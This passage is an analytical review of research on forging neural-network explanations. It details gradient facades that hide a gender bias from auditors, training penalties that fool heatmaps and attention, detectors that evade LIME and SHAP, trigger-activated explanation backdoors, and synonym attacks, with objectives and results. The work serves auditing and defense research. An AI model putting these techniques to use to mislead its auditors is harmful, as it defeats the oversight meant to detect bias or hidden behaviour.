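The table gives P@1, in percent, for the first-token facade. Each pair of numbers compares the original model with the merged one. The last column is for a merged model whose original half went through the shrinking step.

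| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, with shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 | not reported |
| Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 | not reported |

The plain gradient method failed almost completely on three of the four tasks. In the sentiment classifier, the first token's average share of the total score rose from 6.2% to 67.8%, and to 91.1% with the shrinking step. The stop-word facade was nearly as effective, raising P@1 under the plain gradient method from 13.9% to 97.2% on sentiment, from 5.1% to 79.2% on inference and from 2.9% to 87.9% on the biographies.

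These figures may be slightly inflated. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each facade during training, kept the one with the highest mean attribution on the validation set, and measured the results on that same set. In the instructions for their code, they also recommend choosing the version to merge by hand, based on the logged scores. But increases of 80 or 90 percentage points are far too large for this selection to explain, and a real forger could also choose the best of several versions.

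Merging also worked on LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. After merging, the first token had the top plain-gradient score in 81.2% of sentiment texts, up from 2.1%. The method is not specific to BERT, since any two networks with the same outputs can be added together.

The training objective has no term that lowers a particular token's score, and Wang and colleagues did not report how the merged models ranked the tokens that the facade did not promote. If those tokens mostly kept their order, an analyst who ignored the promoted words could still see much of the original heatmap.

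### Why SmoothGrad failed

SmoothGrad's averaging should remove slopes that change direction over very short distances. For the sine ripple 0.01 sin(200π x₁), noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the average slope by

exp(−(200πσ)²/2)

With noise of σ = 0.001, 82% of the slope remains, but almost none remains at σ = 0.01, which is one full wavelength. Moderate noise would therefore expose a forgery that relied on such a fine ripple.

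The facades held up much better. On sentiment, SmoothGrad gave the first token the top score in 98.3% of texts, compared with 99.5% for the plain gradient. This suggests that the facade's slope keeps roughly the same direction across the region covered by the noise. Wang and colleagues did not state how much noise they added, so the size of that region is unclear. If they added very little, SmoothGrad was almost the same calculation as the plain gradient, and its failure would be unsurprising.

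On question answering, SmoothGrad's averaging made the first-token forgery stronger, raising P@1 from 49.0% under the plain method to 62.7%. Perhaps the original model's gradients varied more from copy to copy than the facade's, so averaging canceled more of them. However, the stop-word facade's P@1 on the same task barely changed, from 40.8% under the plain method to 40.3% under SmoothGrad.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a similar manipulation of image classifiers, which were trained so that their plain gradients highlighted an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. The training targeted only plain gradients, but SmoothGrad's heatmaps also became uninterpretable. Adding noise, as SmoothGrad does, is therefore a poor safeguard unless an analyst knows that the forged gradient varies over shorter distances than the noise covers.

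### Why Integrated Gradients mostly held up

Without the shrinking step, the facade hardly changed the Integrated Gradients scores for BERT. In sentiment analysis, the first token's average share of the score rose only from 3.8% to 4.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, arguing that the original and merged models are similar enough to get similar scores. But plain gradients also have that property, and the facade did distort them, so implementation invariance can't explain the difference between the two methods.

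Completeness is a better explanation. If the facade's output is almost uniform at both the baseline and the text, its contributions must add up to almost zero. Large contributions could still cancel, as the scores of 10 and −9 nearly did in the earlier toy model, but the training objective concerned gradients at real texts and did not encourage this.

The facade's results before merging support this account. On the facade alone, Integrated Gradients ranked the first token highest in 100% of sentiment texts, as intended, and gave it 98.2% of the total score. But rescaling the scores to sum to 1 hid how small they were. Once merging added the original model's larger scores, the facade's scores had little effect on the result.

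On sentiment, the shrinking step raised P@1 under Integrated Gradients to 47.8% for the first token and 46.7% for stop words. Accuracy barely changed, at 92.4% and 92.7%. On inference, the step raised P@1 only to 5.6% and 6.2%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap between the tasks.

One possible reason is the baseline. Shrinking the gradients at real texts cannot completely remove the original model's scores, because they must still add up to the change in its output between the baseline and the text. That change is small when the model already favors the same label at the baseline, so the facade's scores can then dominate. On a balanced two-label task, this could happen for about half of the texts, which would fit the sentiment results. The inference results would need a further explanation, such as a baseline at which the model doesn't strongly favor any label.

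The LSTM results show that P@1 can miss a partial effect. With the first-token facade, P@1 under Integrated Gradients fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, but the first token's average share of the score rose from 5.2% to 18.1%. The facade moved a substantial part of the score to the first token but rarely made it the highest-ranked token.

These results do not show that Integrated Gradients is safe from a facade, because every facade in the study was trained against the plain gradient method. A developer who expected an auditor to use Integrated Gradients could include that method's scores in the training objective. Wang and colleagues did not try this, which would require gradients at several points along each path and would probably be harder.

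### The weaker result on question answering

On SQuAD, the first-token facade on its own gave the first token the highest plain-gradient score in 99.7% of texts and 94.8% of the total score. After merging, these figures fell to 49.0% and 11.4%, evidently because the original model's gradients were still large enough to keep most of the score. The training objective does not prevent this. In a passage of a hundred tokens or more, 11.4% can still be the largest share because the rest of the score is divided among many other tokens.

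The stop-word facade did worse, raising the average share of stop words only from 22.5% to 29.6% and reducing exact match by 3.6 points. The shrinking step might have helped, but Wang and colleagues reported it only for sentiment and inference. The facade was therefore less effective and reduced performance more on the one task where the model had to choose among many possible answers than on tasks with two or three labels. A single dataset can't show whether the number of possible answers was the reason.

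### What a reduction to stop words proves

With the stop-word facade, the share of stop words in the sentiment texts left after input reduction rose from 21.7% to 61.5%. Only stop words remained in 28.3% of texts, compared with 4.8% for the original model. The share of stop words rose from 16.0% to 63.1% in the reduced premises for inference, but only from 24.2% to 28.1% on question answering.

Wang and colleagues call such explanations nonsensical and say that they wrongly imply that stop words matter most. But the procedure checks the prediction after each removal, so the reduction is accurate in the sense that the merged model gives the remaining stop words the same label as the full text.

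Reducing a text to stop words proves little, because a classifier has to give every input some label. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the fragment "of the" as positive. Any positive review containing that phrase can then shrink to "of the", regardless of why the model labeled the full review positive. If half of the reviews are positive, this could happen in up to half of all reviews. A version of the procedure that kept three candidate reductions at each step, instead of one, left only stop words in 49.5% of sentiment texts. The figure was 0.8% on question answering, where a fragment of a question will rarely lead to the same answer, although the facade was also weaker on that task.

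In the inference task, the shortened input keeps even more of the information needed to predict the label. Wang and colleagues shortened only the premise, so the model could still read the whole hypothesis. Models for this task often learn shortcuts, so they may be able to predict the label from the hypothesis almost regardless of what remains of the premise.

Many different fragments of a text may be enough to produce its label, and the importance scores determine which one the procedure finds. The facade steers it toward fragments made of stop words. An analyst is misled if they conclude from such a fragment that the model relied on those words in the full text. That is a separate claim, which they could test by deleting the stop words from the full review and checking whether the label changes, or by deleting a word such as "solid" and leaving the stop words in.

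### Wasted word replacements

The first-token facade typically made HotFlip waste one replacement. HotFlip changed the original model's prediction with a single replacement for 31.7% of sentiment texts, but needed two replacements to change the merged model's prediction for 31.4%.

The stop-word facade caused HotFlip to waste more replacements, because a sentence can contain several stop words. In Wang and colleagues' example review, "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", HotFlip replaced "solid" and "examination" for the original model, but "a", "examination", "of" and "the" for the merged model. When the original half had also gone through the shrinking step, HotFlip needed an average of 6.6 replacements to change the prediction on sentiment and 5.5 on inference.

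Wang and colleagues conclude that HotFlip is nearly useless for analyzing the model with the stop-word facade. That is fair if the analyst looks only at which words HotFlip selected. But HotFlip also runs the model after each replacement, and the resulting outputs are much harder to forge. If replacing "a" barely changes the prediction or its probability, the analyst has direct evidence that "a" mattered little, despite its large gradient.

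### Hiding a gender bias

Wang and colleagues used the biographies to test whether a facade could conceal something an auditor would care about. They removed nine out of ten female surgeons and nine out of ten male physicians from the dataset to make gender a strong clue to profession. They then measured the average importance score of pronouns such as "he" and "her". For the merged model, they reused the stop-word facade from the sentiment task, so a developer could train one facade and attach it to models for different tasks.

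| Scoring method | Pronoun score, original model | Pronoun score, merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.017 (15% above the average token) | 0.006 (56% below) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (17% above) | 0.007 (51% below) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 (43% above) | 0.023 (54% above) |

An auditor using plain gradients or SmoothGrad would see the importance of pronouns drop from slightly above average to well below it. With Integrated Gradients, pronouns would stand out a little more than before.

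Even before the forgery, the plain gradient gave only weak evidence of bias. Pronouns scored only 15% above the average token in a model built to be biased, and an auditor might have overlooked that. Wang and colleagues also did not report how often swapping the pronouns changed the predicted profession. The imbalanced training data probably made the model strongly biased, but the experiment does not measure how much bias there was to hide.

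Much of the drop may also be a side effect of rescaling. The facade raised the stop words' share of the total from 15.7% to 62.0%, which cut the share left for all other words from 84.3% to 38.0%. If the pronouns had shrunk in proportion with those other words, their average score would have fallen from 0.017 to about 0.008, compared with the measured 0.006. The pronouns may therefore have lost only a little importance relative to words such as "surgery", and an auditor who ignored the promoted stop words might still have noticed them.

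This calculation assumes that the facade did not promote the pronouns, which is not obvious because Wang and colleagues took their stop words from NLTK, a software library whose standard English list includes "he", "she" and "her". A facade that promoted every word on that list equally should have raised the pronouns' scores. Either the experiment excluded the pronouns or the facade favored other words on the list, and it is unclear from the paper which. An auditor who used the standard list to remove stop words would also remove the pronouns and miss the bias.

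### Scoring methods outside the facade's reach

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the facade should have little effect on methods that use only a model's predictions, because it hardly changes those predictions. These methods include LIME, some versions of SHAP, and Anchors, which looks for words that keep a prediction fixed while the rest of the text varies. They should give nearly the same results for the merged model as for the original. Wang and colleagues expected this from how the methods work and did not report running them. The facade corrupts the additional information about the model that gradients draw on, which is partly why gradients had seemed more trustworthy than these methods.

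Other researchers have built models that fool LIME and SHAP by different means. Wang and colleagues did not know whether a single model could combine these techniques to fool every kind of analysis. They recommended using several analysis methods that differ as much as possible. They also suggested that further training or distillation might remove a facade, but did not test either. In preliminary experiments, they tried to forge gradients by training the original model directly, without a second network, but this noticeably reduced its accuracy.

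### Image models and the missing test on generative models

The experiments most similar to the facade come from image recognition. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds a small "fooling circuit" to an image network to mislead feature visualization, which generates an image to show what one unit responds to. In the paper's example, a unit responds to feathers in natural photographs, but its visualization could show a donut. The circuit includes a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from generated visualizations and switches the unit's behavior accordingly.

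Like the facade, this method adds components that don't change the model's ordinary behavior, but it depends on detecting the analysis. Feature visualization uses artificial images, which a classifier can learn to recognize. An auditor can compute importance scores on ordinary texts, which give a circuit no special input to detect, so the facade has to mislead on the same texts where the model must predict correctly.

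A later paper, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), presents a way to replace a unit's feature visualization with an arbitrary image without adding a circuit or otherwise changing the network's architecture. This removes the most obvious sign of tampering, but the technique was designed for image networks and does not forge importance scores.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or extension of the facade method on a generative language model. Research on forged explanations has continued, but mostly on other kinds of models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates heatmaps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and describes earlier work as largely restricted to image classifiers. Noppel's doctoral thesis on attacks against importance scores, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial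 Environments* (2026), includes experiments on traffic signs and Android malware but has no chapter on generative language models.

The construction would carry over to generative models, which are also built from embeddings, weight matrices, normalization and attention heads. A facade could add a small amount to the raw score of every token in the vocabulary. Keeping the behavior unchanged would be harder, because each generated token is a separate prediction that affects all later ones. If a facade changed the model's choice at 1% of tokens, independently of one another, only about 13% of 200-token answers would stay identical. Many of the altered answers might be just as good, so customers might not notice, but a direct comparison with the original model would quickly show the difference.

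The missing experiment matters because developers now use gradient scores to control generative models as well as to inspect them. *GrAInS* (2025) uses Integrated Gradients to find the tokens that push a model most strongly toward a preferred or an unwanted answer, then uses those tokens to steer the model. It favors Integrated Gradients because plain gradients can vanish when a model is confident. This choice also happens to avoid the scoring method that the facade fooled most easily. A facade trained against Integrated Gradients would be the more relevant test for such a system, and the 2020 results are not enough to predict its outcome.

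## Experiments that train the model itself to mislead

A developer can also forge importance scores without adding a second network. The developer trains an existing model further, with an added term in the training objective that measures how far the model's importance scores are from the desired ones. The altered model keeps its architecture and size, so it has no blocks of zeros for an auditor to find. However, the same weights must produce both accurate predictions and false scores, and these aims can conflict.

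### Forging the heatmaps of image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tried this on three image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They minimized

classification loss + λ × fooling penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their passive fooling makes heatmaps uninformative, while their active fooling makes them highlight a specific wrong object. They tested three passive penalties:

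- **Location fooling** penalizes the squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. Like the facade that promoted the first token, it directs importance to a chosen position.
- **Top-k fooling** penalizes high scores on the pixels that ranked in the top k percent for the original model. It hides what mattered without specifying where the importance should go instead.
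- **Center-mass fooling** moves the heatmap's center of gravity as far as possible from its original position.

The active fooling experiment used composite images containing both an African elephant and a fire truck. A training penalty pushed the heatmap for each object toward the original model's heatmap for the other.

During training, a scoring method produces the heatmaps that the penalty measures. Heo and colleagues used either layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to make a coarse heatmap. They then tested whether the forgery also worked on methods the penalty had not targeted. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images on which passive fooling succeeded, judged by a threshold they chose. Each cell shows the median and range over nine combinations of classifier and penalty.

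| Method in the penalty | LRP fooled | Grad-CAM fooled | Plain gradient fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 63% (27–100%) | 46% (1–67%) | 50% (10–88%) |
| Grad-CAM | 5% (0–66%) | 89% (67–100%) | 0% (0–92%) |

Training against LRP often fooled Grad-CAM and the plain gradient as well, but training against Grad-CAM usually fooled only Grad-CAM. Heo and colleagues suggest that some transfer occurs because all three methods use gradients in some form, but they could not explain why it worked better in one direction. They computed the plain gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels, so these figures provide little evidence about gradients at the input, which are the equivalent of token scores.

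The success of active fooling depended heavily on the classifier. When the penalty used LRP, active fooling swapped the elephant and fire truck heatmaps in about 95% of 200 test images for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

The forgeries lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, from starting levels between 72% and 76%. Heo and colleagues also tested whether the training had changed what a classifier relied on. They disturbed the pixels of test images in the order given by a heatmap and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. Following the original heatmap's order weakened the predictions of the original DenseNet121 and a fooled version almost equally. Following the forged heatmap's order weakened predictions less than a random order did. In this case, at least, the fooled model still relied on the old evidence, although its heatmap highlighted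 other pixels.

SmoothGrad was harder to fool than the plain gradient, but how much harder varied between experiments. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to give false plain gradients, the SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincingly false only after the model had lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct category is among its five best guesses). The facade, by contrast, fooled SmoothGrad almost as easily as the plain gradient. The experiments used different data and architectures, and perhaps different amounts of noise, so they don't establish how much protection SmoothGrad gives.

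### Hiding one feature from six methods

Heo and colleagues also used their technique to hide the importance of race and sex in a classifier that predicts income. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, studied this kind of concealment in more detail, using small networks that make decisions from tables of personal data. To hide column j, such as gender, they trained an existing network further on

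L + (α/n) × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

where L is the usual loss, n is the number of people in the training data and xᵢⱼ is the entry for person i in column j. The second term penalizes any slope with respect to gender at the training points. They set α to 3.

The penalty uses only the plain gradient, but it reduced gender's importance under six methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), LIME and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. In one set of networks trained on census data, the number of people for whom gender ranked among the five most important features fell from about 4,500 to 5 under Integrated Gradients, and from about 4,000 to 29 under LIME. Gender's importance also fell for people outside the training data.

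This succeeded more broadly than the facade did, but the altered networks matched the originals less closely. Dimanov and colleagues describe the change in accuracy as small. Across four datasets, accuracy on new data fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points on average, and between 7% and 19% of decisions changed. The facade changed 1% or 2% of predictions on the two text tasks where Wang and colleagues measured agreement.

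Because so many decisions changed, some of the new scores may be accurate. Retraining can shift a network's reliance from one column to another. For example, Dimanov and colleagues point out that a network that stops using the gender column may infer gender from marital status. LIME's low scores also suggest a real change, because LIME measures how predictions respond to substantial changes in the inputs, not just infinitely small ones.

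Dimanov and colleagues argue that the altered networks did not simply learn to ignore the hidden column. These networks were more accurate than networks trained with that column held constant, and in some cases their average output still varied with it. A network can use a feature while hiding it from gradients if its output is flat at the feature's recorded values and changes steeply between them. A forger can do the same with word embeddings, because they are also separate points.

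They also measured fairness directly, for example by comparing how often men and women received the favorable outcome. The altered networks became fairer on some measures and features and less fair on others, with no consistent pattern. Gender's near-zero score therefore did not indicate whether the network treated men and women equally. This is partly a limit of all such scores, even when no one has manipulated them, because a model that never uses gender can still discriminate through other features.

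### The cost of direct training on text

In preliminary experiments on text, Wang and colleagues found that training the model directly noticeably reduced its accuracy, though they gave no figures. The image results of Heo and colleagues may not contradict this. Heo and colleagues considered a loss of two or three points acceptable, but a loss of that size would be noticeable compared with the facade's, which was half a point or less on sentiment and inference tasks.

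Penalizing gradient scores does not always make a language model less accurate. In their shrinking step, Wang and colleagues penalized BERT's gradients on every token, which barely reduced its accuracy on sentiment classification. They also cite Liu and Avci, who used a similar penalty to make text classifiers more accurate. But shrinking all gradients together, or moving them toward words that people consider relevant, is probably easier than moving them away from the words that drive the prediction.

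It is unclear whether anyone has since overcome this problem for gradient scores on a language model. Some later work that extends the same fine-tuning idea is on images. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained image networks to mislead other kinds of analysis. The CLIP attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* involves a model that processes language, but it changes the image rather than the model's weights, and it targets maps of the similarity between parts of an image and a text, not gradients.

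### Low attention on words that still matter

Direct training has worked well on text for a different kind of score. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words that they continued to use. They added this penalty to the ordinary loss:

−λ ln(1 − A)

where A is the share of attention on the words to be hidden. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when those words receive half of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

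Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model needs the hidden words to do well. One was to tell surgeons from physicians, a task that Wang and colleagues later adopted. Another was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based only on the pronouns. In the sentiment task, they attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review, and the hidden words were the entire review. The last task was to predict from a reference letter whether a university had admitted the student, with the student's percentile and rank as the hidden words. The table shows the results for BERT with λ = 0.1.

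| Task | Attention on hidden words | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender | 80.8% → below 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment | 59.0% → below 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |
| Reference letters | 2.6% → below 0.1% | 74.7% → 76.2% | 68.2% |

The last column makes these results convincing. On sentiment, a model without access to the review does no better than guessing, so an accuracy of 90.9% shows that the manipulated model still used the review. The evidence is weaker for occupation, where the hidden words improved accuracy by only about two points.

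Smaller models did not always manage this. An LSTM's accuracy on sentiment fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. In English-to-German translation, Pruthi and colleagues reduced the attention on the source words that corresponded to each translated word. Reducing it from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6.

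Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which a model can use a word that receives almost no attention:

- An LSTM passes information between neighboring tokens before it applies attention. When they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the model still identified gender correctly in more than 99% of biographies.
- A simpler model had no such connections, so it gave the pronouns longer embeddings. A vector of length 100 with an attention weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a vector of length 2 with a weight of 0.5. Setting this model's attention on the pronouns to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

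Both tricks would probably show up in gradients, which account for every route from a word to the output and for the size of the word's embedding, but Pruthi and colleagues did not test this. If they would, that helps explain why attention was so much easier to forge on text than gradients were, because attention weights describe only one step in the calculation and a model can compensate for them elsewhere.

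### What readers made of the forged attention

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the forgery would deceive people. They showed three graduate students biographies with an LSTM's predictions of occupation, with words highlighted according to attention. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three models and said whether gender had influenced the prediction. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

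| Model | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention moved away from gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Attention made as different as possible from the original | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The model in the last row used an earlier method by Wiegreffe and Pinter, which usually put all the attention on a single uninformative word, and the students found that implausible. Pruthi and colleagues' method left attention on relevant words such as "medicine", and the students trusted it almost as much as the original.

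Three readers are too few for the percentages to be precise, and the students were not professional auditors looking for deception. Still, the difference between the two forgeries is relevant to gradients, because a facade that promotes "the" or the first word of every text produces heatmaps like those in the last row, which might make a careful reader suspicious. A forgery that removed importance only from the incriminating words would be more dangerous.

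### Classifiers that recognize LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods rely on altered inputs. For tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each entry, while SHAP replaces some entries with typical values from other records. The altered records often don't resemble any real person's, so a classifier can learn to recognize them.

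Slack and colleagues trained such a detector and combined it with two decision rules. When a record looked real, their classifier used a biased rule that depended only on race or gender. When a record looked artificial, it used a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature. LIME and SHAP mostly triggered the harmless rule, so they attributed the decisions to the unrelated feature.

The tests used data on criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime rates in American communities and German loan applicants. With one unrelated feature, LIME ranked that feature first in 100%, 100% and 91% of cases respectively. On real test records, the classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the biased rule.

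The attack was less effective against SHAP. It displaced the sensitive feature in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute the drop to SHAP's version of completeness, which makes its scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. This tends to spread credit over several features.

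The classifiers built to fool SHAP were also less biased than intended. They agreed with the biased rule on only 91% of real COMPAS records, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities. In the other cases, the detector mistook a real record for an artificial one, so the classifier applied the harmless rule. An explanation that showed no bias would therefore have been correct for up to a quarter of real cases.

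A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Slack and colleagues did not test text and left gradient methods to future work. The attack might also work on text, since LIME deletes words and produces fragments that few people would write. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to counter the attack.

### False scores that appear only with a trigger

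The manipulations so far work on every input, or on every artificial one. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained models that behave normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. An earlier version, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), gives the training objective for each example as

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × difference from the target heatmap

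For ordinary inputs, the target is the original model's heatmap. For inputs with the trigger, it depends on the kind of attack:

- **Fooling explanations:** the prediction stays correct, but the heatmap changes to one that the attacker chose.
- **Red herring:** both the prediction and the heatmap change to ones that the attacker chose.
- **Full disguise:** the prediction changes, but the heatmap stays as it was, so it shows no sign of the trigger.

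Noppel and colleagues applied these attacks to gradient-based, class-activation and propagation methods on images. They also made a red-herring attack on an Android malware detector. The trigger caused the detector to label malware as harmless and highlight harmless features as the reason.

ReLU units complicate this training because the objective depends on how gradients change, and the second derivative of a ReLU is zero. Noppel and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with smooth softplus units during training and restored the ReLUs afterward.

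Unlike a model with a facade, a backdoored model can give accurate scores on every text the auditor picks, because only inputs containing the trigger produce misleading scores. The attack requires cooperation between someone who alters the model and someone who supplies the input. For example, a developer could tell a favored applicant to include a certain phrase. This example is hypothetical, since the experiments covered images and malware.

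### Which manipulation fools which method

| Manipulation | Tested on | Methods fooled | Methods that resisted | Important methods not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facade (Wang and colleagues) | Text | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, mostly | LIME, SHAP, attention |
| Heatmap penalty (Heo and colleagues) | Images | LRP, Grad-CAM, sometimes plain gradient | SmoothGrad, unless accuracy suffers | LIME, SHAP |
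| Slope penalty (Dimanov and colleagues) | Tabular data | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LIME, approximate SHAP | None of the six | SmoothGrad |
| Attention penalty (Pruthi and colleagues) | Text | Attention weights | None reported | Gradients, LIME, SHAP |
| Detector of artificial inputs (Slack and colleagues) | Tabular data | LIME or SHAP, depending on the version | SHAP, by the version for LIME | Gradients |
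| Trigger (Noppel and colleagues) | Images, malware | Gradient, class-activation and propagation methods | None reported | LIME, SHAP |

None of these experiments produced a model that fools every method. Dimanov and colleagues came closest, but they used small networks, and their training changed many of the networks' decisions and may have made the low scores partly accurate. Of their six methods, only LIME works without gradients, because their version of SHAP uses them.

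A forger might be able to combine several penalties. Nanfack and colleagues did something similar with image networks. Their first attack fooled two forms of feature visualization but largely failed against circuits, the small subnetworks that analysts isolate to explain what a unit does. They then added a term that lowered the gradient-based scores used to find circuits, and the new attack fooled all three kinds of analysis. This result doesn't show whether a language model could be trained with penalties for gradients, attention and LIME together without losing accuracy.

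No combination of penalties would mislead an auditor who swaps "her" for "his" in realistic biographies and compares the model's predictions, unless the predictions changed.

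## Experiments that reword the text

Someone who cannot change the model has to change the input to get misleading scores. Researchers first did this with images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) altered pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 so that a classifier gave the same label but the heatmap changed greatly. Their attacks worked against Integrated Gradients, among other methods, and against explanations that identify the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Sarpong and Commey explain that such attacks are possible because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly where the network's output barely changes.

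A changed word is easier to notice than a changed pixel, and it may alter the meaning of the text. The main experiments on text replace words but don't insert or delete any, because texts of different lengths have different numbers of importance scores, which makes them harder to compare.

### Searching for the most disruptive synonyms

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced TextExplanationFooler, which searches for a rewording in two steps:

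1. **Rank the words.** The search blanks out each word in turn by setting its embedding to zero, and measures how much the importance scores of the text change. Words that cause a large change come first.
2. **Replace them.** For each word in that order, skipping stop words, the search looks up 15 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech. Among those that leave the label unchanged, it keeps the one that moves the scores furthest from the original scores.

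The search stops once it has replaced a set share of the words, at most 40% in the experiments. It measures the change in scores as (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation is similar to rank correlation, but it compares the scores themselves instead of their order.

The search needs no access to the model's weights, but it needs the scores for many trial versions of the text. Replacing four words in a 45-word news item, the average length in one of the datasets, takes roughly 100 sets of scores. A company's own staff could get these easily, but a job applicant probably could not.

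Ivankay and colleagues tested the search on news articles, fake news, restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and two sets of film reviews. They trained three older classifier designs and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They scored word importance with Integrated Gradients, with a version of the plain gradient method and, where the model had them, with attention weights. For comparison, they ran an attack that followed the same rules about stop words and parts of speech but chose words and synonyms at random.

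The search lowered the correlation with the original scores more than the random attack did for every dataset, classifier and scoring method. Under the two gradient methods, no classifier's scores were clearly more stable than the others'. Attention weights in transformers were somewhat more stable, though BERT's later layers were easier to disturb than its earlier ones.

They also randomized each step separately. The attack worked almost as well as the full search when it took words in random order but still chose the best synonym for each. It did little better than the random attack when it ranked the words but chose synonyms at random. The search therefore succeeds mainly by trying many synonyms and keeping the most disruptive, so a shorter list of acceptable synonyms should weaken it.

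### When "rumsfeld" becomes "clinton"

The paper's first example is a news item about Romania trying to attract an American military base. The search replaced three of about 40 words: "rumsfeld" became "clinton", "location" became "places" and "romania" became "rumania". The classifier still labeled the item as world news, with a confidence of 0.97 instead of 0.99. The Pearson correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the replacements was −0.07, so they were essentially unrelated.

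Ivankay and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, but readers would notice this one. Replacing Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defense secretary, with a Clinton makes the report false. The label still fits because both versions are about international affairs. However, a classifier could easily have learned different associations for the two names, and if so, the scores ought to change.

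In the second example, the search changed a film review's praise for "friday-night excitement and milla power" to "friday-night arousal and milla wattage", and the correlation fell to 0.18. This rewording keeps more of the meaning, but an editor would still question it. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.7 in most of the experiments, so a high score evidently does not rule out changes that a reader would object to.

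### Attacks without access to the scores

A writer who can't request scores could prepare the rewording on a different model. Ivankay and colleagues reworded texts against one classifier and scoring method, then measured the effect on others. The transferred rewordings disturbed the scores more than random ones did. With about 10% of the words replaced, some lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random rewordings. The transferred rewordings were still much less effective than those made for the model under attack.

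A method that needs even less computation uses a fixed list of replacements. Ivankay and colleagues attacked half of each test set, counted which replacement the search had chosen most often for each word, and sorted the list by frequency. They then applied the list to the other half without querying any model, and this also worked better than random rewording.

The replacements are awkward. In film reviews, the most common replacement for "movie" was "cinematographic" and for "great" was "whopping", so "a great movie" would become "a whopping cinematographic". In news, "oil" became "tar" and "new" became "nouvelle". Using such a list could disrupt the heatmaps of texts that only software reads, but a human reader would soon become suspicious.

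### What random rewording does on its own

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack called ExplainFooler. It starts with the words whose removal most affects the prediction, instead of those that most affect the scores. It considers up to 50 neighbors of each word and adds a check that the whole sentence keeps roughly the same meaning. Sinha and colleagues compared it with choosing at random among rewordings that passed the same checks.

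The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients scores for sentences from film reviews (SST-2). In each pair, the first number is for the search, using the more effective of its two objectives overall, and the second is for random choice.

| Share of words changed | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
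| 10–20% | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
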